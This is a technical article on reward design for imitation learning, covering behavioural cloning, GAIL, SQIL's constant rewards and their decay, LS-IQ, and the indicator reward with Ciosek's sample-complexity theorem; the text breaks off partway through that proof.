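# Reward design for imitation learning without a learned reward function

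## How imitation becomes a reinforcement learning problem

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. It suits tasks that people can show more easily than they can score; *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives driving and conversation as examples. The most direct method trains the agent to predict the expert's next action. Other methods use reinforcement learning, which trains the agent by trial and error using a numerical reward. Many of these methods learn the reward from the recordings. A simpler approach uses a fixed rule, written before training starts, to reward the agent at each step according to how well its behaviour agrees with the recordings. A reward given by such a rule is called an agreement reward.

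### The basic terms on a small example

In a small example, an agent can be in one of five states, each describing its situation at one moment. Three states, s1, s2 and s3, form a path to a final state, end. The fifth state, u, is off the path. In every state except end, the agent chooses between two actions, "forward" and "turn". On the path, forward leads to the next state and turn leads to u. In u, forward leaves the agent where it is and turn takes it back to s1. The expert starts at s1 and always goes forward, so a recording of the expert, called a demonstration, contains three state-action pairs: (s1, forward), (s2, forward) and (s3, forward). The demonstration doesn't include u or turn.

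A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each state. In practice it is usually a neural network that outputs a probability for every action. A reward is a number that the agent receives after a step. Suppose for the moment that the true reward of the task is 1 for entering end and 0 for everything else. The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

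return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, the expert's return from s1 is 0.9² = 0.81, because the only reward arrives on the third step. An agent that strays into u and then comes back needs five steps, so its return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The state end is absorbing, which means the agent never leaves it, and by the usual convention the agent receives no further reward there.

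The Q-value of a state-action pair is the return to expect from taking that action in that state and following a given policy afterwards. For the best policy in the chain, the Q-values are these:

| State | Action | Leads to | In the demonstration? | Q-value (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | forward | s2 | yes | 0.81 |
| s1 | turn | u | no | 0.66 |
| s2 | forward | s3 | yes | 0.90 |
| s2 | turn | u | no | 0.66 |
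| s3 | forward | end | yes | 1.00 |
| s3 | turn | u | no | 0.66 |
| u | forward | u | no | 0.66 |
| u | turn | s1 | no | 0.73 |

An agent that always takes the action with the higher Q-value walks straight down the path and turns back if it lands in u. The reward comes at the end, but it affects the Q-values in every earlier state, including the one beside the path. The discount factor γ determines how far back this effect reaches, as Murphy shows on a similar chain. At γ = 0, only the last step before the goal has any value. At γ = 1, every action has the same value because the agent can always reach the goal eventually, so the Q-values give no guidance.

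### Behavioural cloning and drift

Without the true reward, the agent has only the demonstration to learn from. Behavioural cloning treats the demonstration as labelled examples, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels, and trains the policy to give each demonstrated action a high probability. This is ordinary supervised learning. It is fast and needs no trial and error.

The chain shows its weakness. The training objective has three terms, one for each demonstrated pair, and none of them involves u, so the network's output in u doesn't affect its training error. Since every training example had the answer "forward", the network may well output forward in u too, and then the agent stays there for good.

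A good clone will seldom enter u, but it may do so if the network errs slightly or something in the environment pushes the agent aside. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) describes how one mistake can take the learner to observations unlike any in the demonstrations, where it makes further mistakes that take it further away. This happens because the agent is trained on the states the expert visited but, in use, meets the states its own actions lead to. The paper's remedy, DAgger, lets the agent act, asks the expert what to do in the states the agent reached, and retrains on everything collected so far. In the chain, the expert would label u with "turn". DAgger solves the problem directly, but only if an expert remains available to label new states.

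In *SQIL*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) deliberately produced this kind of failure in a car-racing game. When the car started facing along the track, as in the demonstrations, a cloned driver scored 698, about the same as the expert. The clone scored −45, no better than random driving, when the car started at a right angle to the track, and it tended to drive straight ahead into the grass.

More data does not necessarily help. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) cloned human players of Klask, a tabletop game in which each player steers a magnetic peg from beneath the board. The clone tracked the ball, but its pegs ended up along the walls, where the human pegs did not go. Once a collision had pushed a peg into a position the humans had not visited, the policy had no way to recover. They then used between 80,000 and 5 million recorded steps to clone a program trained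 by reinforcement learning. With more data, the clone got steadily better at predicting the program's actions on unseen recordings (R², the share of variance explained, rose from 0.44 to 0.67), but in play it stayed about 0.015 goals per episode behind the program at every data size. We would expect this pattern from drift, but it does not prove that drift was the cause, because Sohm and colleagues did not isolate the opponent's contribution, and with five training runs per size, noise could mask a small gain.

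Reddy and colleagues distinguish two incentives that an imitator needs, one to copy the expert in demonstrated states and one to return to those states after leaving them. Cloning supplies only the first. Reinforcement learning can supply both if there is a reward to maximise, because the value it assigns to an action depends on what comes after.

### Learning the reward from the demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, then trains a policy on that reward. More than one reward function can explain the same demonstrations. In the chain, a reward of 1 for entering end makes the expert's behaviour optimal, but so does a reward of 0 for everything, which makes any behaviour optimal. Methods therefore add a principle for choosing among the candidates. A common one assumes that the probability of a trajectory (a whole sequence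 of states and actions) grows exponentially with its total reward. The bigger practical problem is the amount of computation required. The classic algorithms propose a reward, run reinforcement learning to see what behaviour it produces, adjust the reward and repeat, so they solve a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe many of these algorithms as extremely computationally demanding for this reason.

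Ho and Ermon's own method, GAIL, merges the two loops and is the standard example of adversarial imitation. A second neural network, the classifier, learns to distinguish the agent's state-action pairs from the expert's. The agent gets a high reward for pairs that the classifier rates as likely to be the expert's. Training alternates between collecting data from the agent, updating the classifier on that data, and moving the policy a small step towards higher reward. If all goes well, training ends when the classifier can no longer separate the two, which means that the agent visits the same states and takes the same actions in them, in the same proportions, as the expert. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance.

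Training is difficult because the reward keeps changing while the agent learns to maximise it. If the classifier improves much faster than the agent, the reward can become extremely large. A common formula is −log(1 − D), where D is the classifier's probability that a pair came from the expert. The reward is about 0.7 at D = 0.5 and about 6.9 at D = 0.999, so an overconfident classifier can produce very large rewards for poor behaviour. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes this failure and a fix that caps the reward. The reward can also vary too little to guide the agent. In the Klask experiments, the classifier correctly ranked positions by how close the peg was to the ball, but its outputs in that test only ranged from 0.50 to 0.52, and the agent settled into passive play near the centre. Sohm and colleagues caution that the agent could issue much faster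 commands than the expert, so the classifier may have separated them on speed alone. The problem remains when the agent is a language model. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains such a classifier on reasoning traces and relies on stored past examples, several classifier updates per policy update and clipped rewards to keep training stable.

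### Fixing the reward in advance

The alternative is to choose the reward rule before training and then run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm once. A simple version, from *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Ciosek, 2021), sets the reward to 1 if the state-action pair occurs in the demonstrations and to 0 otherwise. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then use this reward, with no classifier to train or balance against the policy.

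Even this crude rule gives the agent the missing incentive to return to the demonstrated states. In the chain, it rewards only going forward from s1, s2 and s3. Neither action in u earns a reward, but turn leads back to s1, where the rewarded steps begin, while forward wastes a step. Turn therefore has the higher Q-value in u, although no demonstration showed it. The agent has to discover this by trial and error, so it needs an environment or a simulator to practise in.

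A fixed reward saves a moderate amount of computing time. In Ciosek's comparison on a simulated hopping robot, with the same underlying algorithm and number of practice steps, GAIL took 214 minutes and a fixed reward took 99. Cloning took 17 seconds. Most of the remaining time with a fixed reward goes to simulating the environment, which is necessary whatever the reward. The stronger argument for a fixed reward is that it gives the agent a target that doesn't change during training. However, any loophole in it also stays open throughout training, whereas an adversarial classifier keeps adapting to whatever currently distinguishes the agent from the expert.

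The line between fixed and learned rewards needs some care, because several methods sit close to it:

- **A fixed rule** has no trained parts. Anyone with the demonstrations and the formula can compute the reward for any step before the agent has taken one. Ciosek's rule is of this kind. Soft Q imitation learning, which gives 1 to the expert's recorded steps and 0 to the agent's own, also trains no reward model, but there the payment depends on whose data a step came from.

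- **A frozen reward model** does involve learning, but only once. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, train a network on the expert's state-action pairs to reproduce the outputs of another network with random, unchanging weights. Its error tends to be small on pairs like the expert's and larger elsewhere, and the reward falls as the error grows. After that the reward never changes. To the reinforcement learning algorithm this looks just like a fixed rule. The difference is that the reward for unfamiliar behaviour depends on how a trained network happens to generalise, which is harder to inspect than a formula.

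- **An implicit reward** has no network or formula of its own. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, train only a Q-function and read the reward off it, by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the Q-value of the step. The table above shows the idea. For going forward from s2, 0.90 − 0.9 × 1.00 = 0, and for going forward from s3, 1.00 − 0 = 1, which are the true rewards of those steps. (IQ-Learn uses a smoothed version of the next state's value.) Training needs no adversary, but every update to the Q-function amounts to a new reward, so the reward is not fixed.

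- **A reward learned throughout** changes as the agent trains, as in GAIL. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) also belongs here. It uses a frozen random network much as Wang and colleagues do, but it keeps updating the reward alongside the policy.

*SR-Reward* (2025) is a borderline case. It learns its reward from the demonstrations alone, so the agent's behaviour does not affect the reward, but the reward still changes while the policy trains. The practical test is whether the reward for every possible step is set before the agent starts to practise. Fixed rules and frozen models both pass this test, but only fixed rules do so without learning a reward function.

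### What every rule has to settle

To reward the agent for agreeing with the expert, we have to decide what to compare. Suppose the agent in the chain turns off at s1, turns back, and then walks to the end, so its actions are turn, turn, forward, forward, forward. If the rule compares state-action pairs, three of the five steps match the demonstration. If it compares actions by position and ignores the states, only the third action matches. If it requires the whole trajectory to match, the agent gets no reward, even though it recovered and completed the task.

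The rule also needs a measure of closeness. Exact matching works when there are a few distinct actions, but it fails when actions are continuous, such as a steering angle. Random exploration will almost never hit the expert's exact value and, as Wang and colleagues point out, all other actions then look equally bad. For such tasks, Ciosek replaces the all-or-nothing reward with one that falls with the squared distance to the nearest demonstrated state-action pair.

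The states in which the rule scores the agent also matter. In closed-loop training, the agent's own actions determine which states it meets next, so it will sometimes reach u and can learn to leave. In recorded-state training, the agent chooses actions only for single steps taken from the demonstrations. It never sees u, so rewards on those steps do no more than cloning did to teach it "turn". Reinforcement learning therefore does not protect against drift if the agent trains only on the expert's states.

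Finally, the rule must specify what happens after an episode (one run through the task) ends, because this can change which behaviour is best. Suppose the rule gives a reward of 1 for each demonstrated step and nothing after the end. An agent that goes forward from s3 receives its last reward. An agent that turns at s3 gives up that reward, but it can go back to s1 and be rewarded for the same steps again. Whether the detour is better depends on the discount factor and on the reward in the absorbing state, where the agent stays after the episode ends.

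## Constant rewards: one for the expert's data, zero for the agent's

Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL) gives each of the expert's steps a reward of 1 and each of the agent's steps a reward of 0, even when the agent does just what the expert would have done. The agent can still learn without ever earning a reward, because the underlying algorithm learns from stored steps regardless of who took them. The agent can therefore learn that the expert's steps are valuable and that some of its own unrewarded steps lead to the expert's.

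### How the algorithm works

SQIL modifies soft Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm that stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains a Q-function on random samples from it. Reddy and colleagues made three changes:

1. Before training, they fill the buffer with the demonstrations and attach a reward of 1 to each step.
2. While the agent practises, they add its steps to the buffer with a reward of 0.
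3. They draw half of each training batch from the demonstrations and half from the agent's experience, however much experience has piled up.

The demonstrations stay in the buffer throughout, while the agent's oldest steps make way for new ones once the buffer is full.

A stored step has the form (s, a, s′): a state, an action, and the state that followed. For a set D of steps that all carry the reward r, the squared soft Bellman error is

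δ²(D, r) = average over D of [Q(s, a) − (r + γV(s′))]²

V(s′) = log Σ exp Q(s′, a′), with the sum running over all actions a′

Q(s, a) is the network's current estimate of the step's value, γ is the discount factor, and V(s′) is the "soft" value of the next state. The error compares the estimate with a target, which is the reward of the step plus the discounted value of the state it led to. SQIL adjusts the network to reduce

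δ²(D_demo, 1) + λ δ²(D_agent, 0)

where D_demo holds the demonstrations, D_agent holds the agent's own steps, and λ is the weight on the agent's data. Reddy and colleagues recommend λ = 1 as a default.

The soft value is a smoothed maximum. If two actions have Q-values of 2.71 and 2.20, the ordinary maximum is 2.71 and the soft value is 3.18. The excess is a bonus for keeping more than one action open. The matching policy picks each action with a probability proportional to exp Q(s, a), so it doesn't always take the best one.

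The table shows the effect of these rewards on the chain from the previous section, using γ = 0.9 and, for simplicity, the ordinary maximum instead of the soft one. The open-source library imitation makes the same simplification, and according to its documentation, the term "soft" could therefore mislead. The agent has so far practised only in u.

| Stored step | Taken by | Reward | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
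| s3, forward, end | expert | 1 | 1.00 |
| s2, forward, s3 | expert | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 1.00 = 1.90 |
| s1, forward, s2 | expert | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 1.90 = 2.71 |
| u, turn, s1 | agent | 0 | 0.9 × 2.71 = 2.44 |
| u, forward, u | agent | 0 | 0.9 × 2.44 = 2.20 |

State s1 is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Returning to it from u immediately is therefore worth 2.44, while waiting one step first is worth 2.20, so the agent has an incentive to return at once, which cloning does not provide.

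The table assumes that once the agent returns to the path, it stays on it to the end rather than leaving at s3 to collect the rewards again. By these numbers, though, that detour would be worth more than finishing (2.20 against 1.00).

The incentive to return also weakens with distance. For an agent 20 steps away from s1, heading back immediately is worth about 0.33 and waiting a step first about 0.30, a difference so small that the soft policy would choose almost at random. With γ = 0.99, heading back would still be worth about 2.4. *Discriminator Soft Actor Critic without Extrinsic Rewards* (2020) criticises SQIL for this weak incentive. If the agent starts far from the demonstrated states, nearly every reward around it is zero, and value spreads back to it only after exploration happens to reach one of those states.

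### Where the one and the zero come from

Reddy and colleagues derived these rewards from behavioural cloning. If the policy comes from a soft Q-function, it takes action a in state s with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), so the cloning loss on one demonstrated step is V(s) − Q(s, a). This loss depends only on the differences between Q-values within a state, so adding 5 to both Q-values in s1 leaves it unchanged.

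As in IQ-Learn, the Q-function implies a reward for each step, Q(s, a) − γV(s′). Cloning ignores where actions lead, so the rewards implied by a cloned network can take any value outside the demonstrations. In 2014, Piot, Geist and Pietquin proposed a sparsity penalty on the total size of the implied rewards, which favours Q-functions whose implied rewards are close to zero almost everywhere. In the chain, an implied reward near 0 for turning in u requires Q(u, turn) to be close to γV(s1), so the penalty carries the value of s1 back to u.

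Piot and colleagues summed the penalty over all states and actions, which is impossible when states are continuous. Reddy and colleagues estimate it from the demonstrations and the agent's own steps, and they square the implied rewards where the original took absolute values. (A squared penalty shrinks rewards but seldom makes them exactly zero, so "sparse" describes the motivation better than the result.) For a demonstrated step, with a penalty weight of k, the cloning loss and the penalty add up to

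V(s) − Q(s, a) + k[Q(s, a) − γV(s′)]²

Completing the square turns this into

k[Q(s, a) − γV(s′) − 1/(2k)]² + V(s) − γV(s′) − 1/(4k)

The first term is now the squared soft Bellman error for a step with a reward of 1/(2k), which is 1 if k = ½. The cloning loss, which favors giving demonstrated actions a high probability, has become a constant positive reward. The agent's own steps have only the penalty and no cloning loss, so their reward stays at 0.

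The constant 1/(4k) has no effect on training, but V(s) − γV(s′) does. Reddy and colleagues set γ to 1, so when this term is summed along a demonstration, the values of later states cancel and only V(s₀), the value of the initial state, remains. SQIL omits V(s₀), so its correspondence with penalised cloning is close but inexact. When γ is below 1, the sum also leaves (1 − γ) times the value of each later state. In practice, the omission helped SQIL.

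The derivation explains the choice of rewards, but Reddy and colleagues had no proof that SQIL reproduces the expert's state-action distribution even with unlimited demonstrations.

### What the experiments found

In the car-racing test, Reddy and colleagues gave SQIL and GAIL the same 20 demonstrations as the behavioural clone and trained all three from images. SQIL and GAIL used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, so they differed only in the reward. Both trained either from the normal start or with the car starting at a right angle to the track.

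From the rotated start, SQIL scored 375, the expert 480, the clone −45 and GAIL −97. SQIL learned to turn tightly through the grass back onto the road and then drove on as the expert did. From the normal start, SQIL and the expert both scored 704.

This is good evidence for the incentive to return, but SQIL was trained from the rotated start, and cloning cannot learn from practice. The result therefore shows what practice with constant rewards adds. It does not show that SQIL can handle starting positions absent from its training. The comparison with GAIL is less informative because GAIL also failed from the easier, normal start, where it scored −66, about the same as random driving. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training a classifier on images.

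The second main test was Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent must land a small spacecraft. This test also included versions of SQIL with one part removed, to see which parts mattered. The table gives success rates, averaged over five training runs, from a starting position that never occurred in the 100 demonstrations and from the usual one.

| Method | New start | Usual start |
|---|---|---|
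| Expert | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| SQIL | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| GAIL | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Penalised cloning (keeps the initial-state term) | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| SQIL, practice steps from a random policy | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| SQIL, discount factor of 0 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| SQIL, no practice steps | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Random actions | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Every trained method does well from the usual start, so the new start gives the more useful comparison. Without practice steps, SQIL's success rate there falls to 0.12, little better than cloning. Removing those steps corresponds to deleting the two rows for u in the chain. With a discount factor of 0, SQIL keeps the practice steps but value cannot flow back from the demonstrated states, and success drops to 0.41, still far above cloning. This may be because pushing Q-values towards zero in unfamiliar states makes the policy more random there,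 and random actions sometimes return the craft to familiar positions, whereas a clone can assign high probability to a wrong action. Collecting the practice steps with a random policy gives 0.47, presumably because such a policy seldom visits the states that the trained agent will meet.

Performance is 23 percentage points lower with the initial-state term. Reddy and colleagues call this surprising and conclude only that the term degrades performance. The term lowers the value of the state where the demonstrations begin, which may also weaken the agent's incentive to return there.

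The Lunar Lander figures are each method's best success rate over any 100 consecutive episodes during training, so they would hide a later decline. Another version of GAIL scored 0.98 from the new start because its reward happened to favour ending the episode. The recommended value of λ is 1, but Reddy and colleagues used 0.01 for the car-racing game and one millionth for Lunar Lander. Even a weight of one millionth raised the success rate from 0.12 to 0.89, probably because nothing else in the loss determines the Q-values in states outside the demonstrations.

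The remaining experiments used λ = 1. SQIL beat cloning on three Atari games (Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders). It also beat a version of GAIL corrected for its bias about episode endings, although the uncorrected version did better than SQIL on Breakout. On two simulated bodies, a humanoid and the two-legged runner HalfCheetah, SQIL beat cloning and performed about as well as GAIL. That last comparison is uneven because the SQIL scores come from the best ten consecutive training episodes, while the others come from previously published results.

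### Why the reward decays

As the agent improves, it takes more and more of the steps the expert took, and each one enters the buffer with a reward of 0. In the chain, the pair (s1, forward) then appears with a reward of 1 in the demonstrations and with a reward of 0 in the agent's data. The network can give only one Q-value for the pair, so it settles on a compromise. Minimising the squared error leads to the weighted average:

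effective reward = ρ_E / (ρ_E + λρ_A)

Here ρ_E is the share of the expert's steps that fall on the pair, and ρ_A is the share of the agent's steps in the buffer that do. With λ = 1, the effective reward is the expert's share of all visits to the pair. It is 1 for a pair that only the expert visits and 0 for a pair that only the agent visits. When the agent imitates perfectly, ρ_E and ρ_A are equal everywhere, so every demonstrated step has an effective reward of one half.

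The effective reward decays to 1/(1 + λ) when the agent imitates the expert perfectly, but it can fall lower. With λ = 1, that level is 0.5, but the effective reward is 0.25 at a pair the agent visits three times as often as the expert does. So 1/(1 + λ) is not a floor guaranteed by equal sampling from the two sources, although Reddy and colleagues describe it that way.

The same formula appears in adversarial imitation. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the best possible classifier for telling expert from agent also outputs the expert's share, which is one half when the two are indistinguishable. SQIL therefore has much the same changing reward as GAIL, but without a classifier and even though its labels are constant. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) considers only the labels and describes SQIL as a degenerate adversarial method that never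 updates its classifier. It proposes an alternative, AdRIL, which gives the expert's steps a reward of 1 and the agent's past steps a negative reward whose size is proportional to 1/k at training round k.

A drop from 1 to one half halves all rewards, which doesn't change which behaviour is best but does halve the gap in value that the soft policy depends on. In the chain, the value of returning from u falls from 2.44 to 1.22 and the value of waiting from 2.20 to 1.10, so the policy's probability of turning back falls from 56% to 53%. The agent becomes more random just as it gets good, and if it then strays more often, the effective reward on the path rises again. Some oscillation is likely, particularly because the buffer still holds steps from older policies, so the reward lags behind what the agent now does.

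Sampling noise adds to this. Each step in a training batch is labelled 1 or 0 rather than with the average of the two. The label's variance is p(1 − p), where p is the expert's share, so the labels on demonstrated steps are noisiest at p = ½, when imitation is perfect. Garg and colleagues argue that SQIL's updates have no unique point to converge to, because the reward depends on which source a sample came from, so the solution keeps shifting with the samples.

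*Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (2020) provides the most direct evidence of instability. It compares a new adversarial method with GAIL, SQIL and others on simple control tasks, using 10 demonstrations and ten training runs per method. Training lasted twice as long as in the search for good settings, to reveal late failures. The new method reached expert level and stayed there. SQIL's performance dropped from time to time, most severely on tasks with continuous actions, and the problem was worse on simulated walking robots with 25 demonstrations. However, the paper proposes a competing method, GAIL suffered drops as well, and on the walking robots SQIL ran with settings chosen for training the expert. SQIL's drops fit reward decay, but the experiment did not rule out other causes.

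Reddy and colleagues' remedy is to stop training once the squared soft Bellman error reaches a minimum. They report that decay then does no damage, and show curves from two training runs. *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* objects that early stopping is awkward in imitation learning, because without the true reward you can't tell when performance starts to fall. The objection doesn't quite apply here, since this stopping rule uses the training loss instead of the true reward. But two runs are too few to establish how reliably a minimum in the loss coincides with good performance.

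A small λ also limits decay. With λ = 0.01, the effective reward at perfect imitation is 0.99, and with λ at one millionth it is practically 1. The car-racing and Lunar Lander experiments, which make the best case for SQIL, therefore hardly tested decay. As λ approaches 0, the effective reward approaches 1 for every pair the expert visits and 0 for every other pair. This limit is the indicator reward, for which Ciosek later proved the kind of guarantee that SQIL lacks.

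Furuyama, Kuyoshi and Yamane (2024) argue in *Extrinsicaly Rewarded Soft Q Imitation Learning with Discriminator* that giving good imitation a reward of 0 may act as noise. To correct this, they also train a classifier and use its output D, the estimated probability that a step is the expert's. Expert steps receive a reward of ½ + D/2 and agent steps receive D/2. The table shows average returns for three methods on two simulated robots.

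| Robot | Demonstrations | Cloning | SQIL | SQIL with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2 | 797 | 2,112 | 3,521 |
| Walker2d | 8 | 2,110 | 3,990 | 3,930 |
| Walker2d | 32 | 3,757 | 3,906 | 3,922 |
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 382 | 114 | 99 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 599 | 144 | 1,608 |
| HalfCheetah | 8 | 2,622 | 1,874 | 4,515 |
| HalfCheetah | 32 | 3,351 | 4,637 | 4,714 |

The classifier helps a lot when there are few demonstrations, although with only two, neither version learns to run in the HalfCheetah task. With 32 demonstrations, it helps almost not at all. If decay were SQIL's main weakness, the classifier should help most where SQIL imitates best, but it helps least there.

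If D equals the true expert share p, the average reward for a pair is p(½ + p/2) + (1 − p)(p/2), which simplifies to p. The effective reward is therefore the same as in plain SQIL and decays in the same way. However, the two labels for a pair now differ by one half instead of 1, which cuts the variance to a quarter, and a trained classifier can give some credit to steps that only resemble the expert's. The second change probably explains the gains with few demonstrations better than the first. SQIL's scores also held steady in this comparison once it had enough data (3,288 ± 2 on a hopping robot with 32 demonstrations), but training lasted only 500 episodes, too short to show a later decline.

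### SQIL as a way of matching distributions

SQIL began as a modified form of cloning, but later work placed it among the methods that minimise a distance between the expert's and the agent's state-action distributions. The starting point is a general form of inverse reinforcement learning. It looks for a reward r that makes the quantity

(expert's average reward) − (agent's average reward) − (penalty on the size of r)

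as large as possible, while the policy changes to make it as small as possible. (The full version also has a bonus for randomness.) The penalty prevents the reward from growing without limit, and its form determines which distance the policy ends up minimising. Garg and colleagues penalise the squared reward on the expert's steps. The resulting distance is the chi-squared divergence, which adds up (ρ_A − ρ_E)²/ρ_E over all state-action pairs.

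This divergence has no upper limit. Suppose 10% of the agent's steps fall on a pair that makes up 0.1% of the expert's. This one pair contributes 0.099²/0.001, or about 9.8. If the expert never visits the pair, the contribution is infinite. The ideal reward becomes extreme in the same places, which makes training unstable. In their practical version for continuous actions, Garg and colleagues applied the penalty to the agent's steps as well. This worked much better, but their theory did not cover the change.

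Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, supplied the missing analysis. With the penalty on both sources, the policy minimises the chi-squared divergence between the expert's distribution and an equal mixture of the expert's and the agent's. Each pair now contributes (ρ_E − m)²/m, where m is the average of ρ_E and ρ_A. The pair in the example contributes about 0.05, down from 9.8. This divergence is bounded because the mixture always contains at least half of whatever the expert does. The ideal reward is bounded too. With the penalty's scale set to 1, it is

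r* = (ρ_E − ρ_A) / (ρ_E + ρ_A)

which always lies between −1 and 1. This is SQIL's effective reward with λ = 1, doubled and lowered by 1, so that 1 stays at 1, one half becomes 0, and 0 becomes −1.

Al-Hafez and colleagues also showed that solving this problem is equivalent to minimising the squared soft Bellman error with a fixed reward of 1 on the expert's steps and −1 on the agent's. SQIL uses the same procedure but gives the agent's steps a reward of 0. Their derivation cannot produce SQIL's rewards of 1 and 0, because the agent's reward is negative whenever the penalty covers the agent's steps.

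This difference doesn't change the best behaviour in a task that never ends, because adding the same constant to every reward adds the same amount to every return. The interpretation therefore carries over to SQIL. It doesn't carry over directly in a task that can end, because a step with a reward of −1 is worse than having finished, while a step with a reward of 0 is not. The theory also refers to the agent's current distribution, while a replay buffer holds a mixture of past ones.

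The interpretation explains decay better than the derivation from cloning does. A distance-minimising method should have a reward that falls as the agent comes to resemble the expert, since there is less left to correct. The practical problem is keeping the Q-function stable while this happens, and fixed labels help. If every reward lies between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no true return can lie outside the range from −100 to 100, so any target outside it must be an error. Al-Hafez and colleagues clip the targets to this range. They also train the Q-values of the expert's steps directly towards the maximum, without using the network's own estimate of the next state. They admit that this second change has only an intuitive justification, but fixing the targets improved performance considerably. The resulting method, which also treats the end of an episode differently, matched or outperformed SQIL,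 GAIL and IQ-Learn on simulated robots with between 1 and 25 demonstrations.

### Later comparisons and uses

For imitating full demonstrations, SQIL has mostly served as a baseline that newer methods beat. On Atari games with 20 demonstrations, Garg and colleagues report that IQ-Learn scored three to seven times as high as SQIL, on a scale where random play is 0 and the expert is 1. They left SQIL out of their results on simulated robots with a single demonstration because it was not competitive. They also found it uncompetitive when the agent could not practise at all, as expected from the Lunar Lander ablation.

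More recently, *IL-SOAR* (Viel, Viano and Cevher, 2025) compared imitation methods on four simulated robots, with 16 demonstrations each. Its method uses four Q-functions, where standard algorithms use one or two, and steers the agent towards actions on which the Q-functions disagree, since disagreement suggests that the agent hasn't explored those actions enough. When added to two existing imitation methods, it reliably outperformed SQIL and GAIL, most clearly on the two more complex robots. Because the combined methods differ from SQIL in both reward and exploration, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to constant rewards.

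SQIL's rewards have done better when the data show only finished tasks. In *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024) gave robots snapshots of completed tasks, such as an open drawer, with no record of how to get there. The snapshots carried a reward of 1 and everything the robot did carried 0. Across simulated manipulation tasks, these rewards clearly beat both an adversarially trained classifier and another classifier-based method, so Ablett and colleagues made them the default in their own system.

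The Q-values were again the main difficulty. To explore more widely, the system also practises simple auxiliary tasks such as reaching and grasping. With this varied data, the network gave ordinary states higher values than the finished task, which cannot be correct under these rewards, and performance on a simulated arm got worse as training went on. Ablett and colleagues stopped the decline by adding a penalty for Q-values above the average value of the success examples, much like the clipping in LS-IQ. On a real robot arm, the complete system took about 100 minutes to learn to open a drawer and about 200 to learn to open a door. SQIL without the auxiliary tasks and the penalty did not learn either task.

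## Rewarding exactly the demonstrated state-action pairs

Unlike SQIL's labels, the indicator reward depends only on the step itself, whoever took it:

R(s, a) = 1 if (s, a) is in D, and 0 otherwise

where D is the set of state-action pairs in the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues introduced this reward as a thought experiment to motivate their frozen reward model. Ciosek made it a method in its own right and proved a guarantee for it.

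SQIL's effective reward decays as the agent improves, but the indicator reward never changes, so the reinforcement learning problem is an ordinary one with a stationary reward. Unlike SQIL, however, this method must test whether a new pair belongs to D, which with continuous states or actions requires some estimate of the expert's support (the set of pairs the expert ever visits).

### What the theorem guarantees

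Ciosek's theorem covers tasks that never end and have finitely many states and actions. It judges a policy by its average reward per step over the long run. The true reward can be any function with values between 0 and 1, and nobody has to know it. The theorem also makes three assumptions:

- The expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state.
- The expert's policy can lead from any state to any other and does not visit states in a rigid cycle. In technical terms, its Markov chain (the random sequence of states that the policy produces) is irreducible and aperiodic. The expert's long-run behaviour then doesn't depend on where it starts.
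- The trained agent's policy has the same two properties.

The chain from the first section does not qualify because the task ends and the expert never enters u. It would qualify if moving forward from s3 led back to s1, and if one in ten forward moves slipped into u and the expert then turned back.

The guarantee uses total variation distance and mixing time. The total variation distance between two state-action distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of state-action pairs. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The mixing time τ is the number of steps after which the expert's state distribution is within a total variation distance of ¼ of its long-run distribution, whatever the starting state. An expert that circulates quickly through the whole task has a short mixing time.

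Let η be the error we are willing to accept, δ the acceptable probability of failure and |S| the number of states. Ciosek proved that if the demonstrations contain at least

N = max{800|S|, 450 log(2/δ)} × τ³/η²

steps, then with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy that maximises the indicator reward has a state-action distribution within η of the expert's. Its average true reward is also at most η below the expert's.

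GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is never larger than the total variation distance. The guarantee above therefore implies that, with enough data, the indicator reward also achieves GAIL's objective, without a classifier.

### How the proof works

The proof first shows that the demonstrations cover most of what the expert does. Let κ be the total variation distance between the expert's true state-action distribution and the frequencies in the demonstrations. A standard result on Markov chains gives, for any ε above 0,

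κ ≤ ε + √(8|S|τ/N)

with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−ε²N/4.5τ). Pairs missing from the demonstrations have a recorded frequency of zero, so the expert cannot spend more than a share κ of its time on them.

The expert would earn an indicator reward of at least 1 − κ per step, which is nearly 1, so a policy that maximises this reward must earn at least that much.

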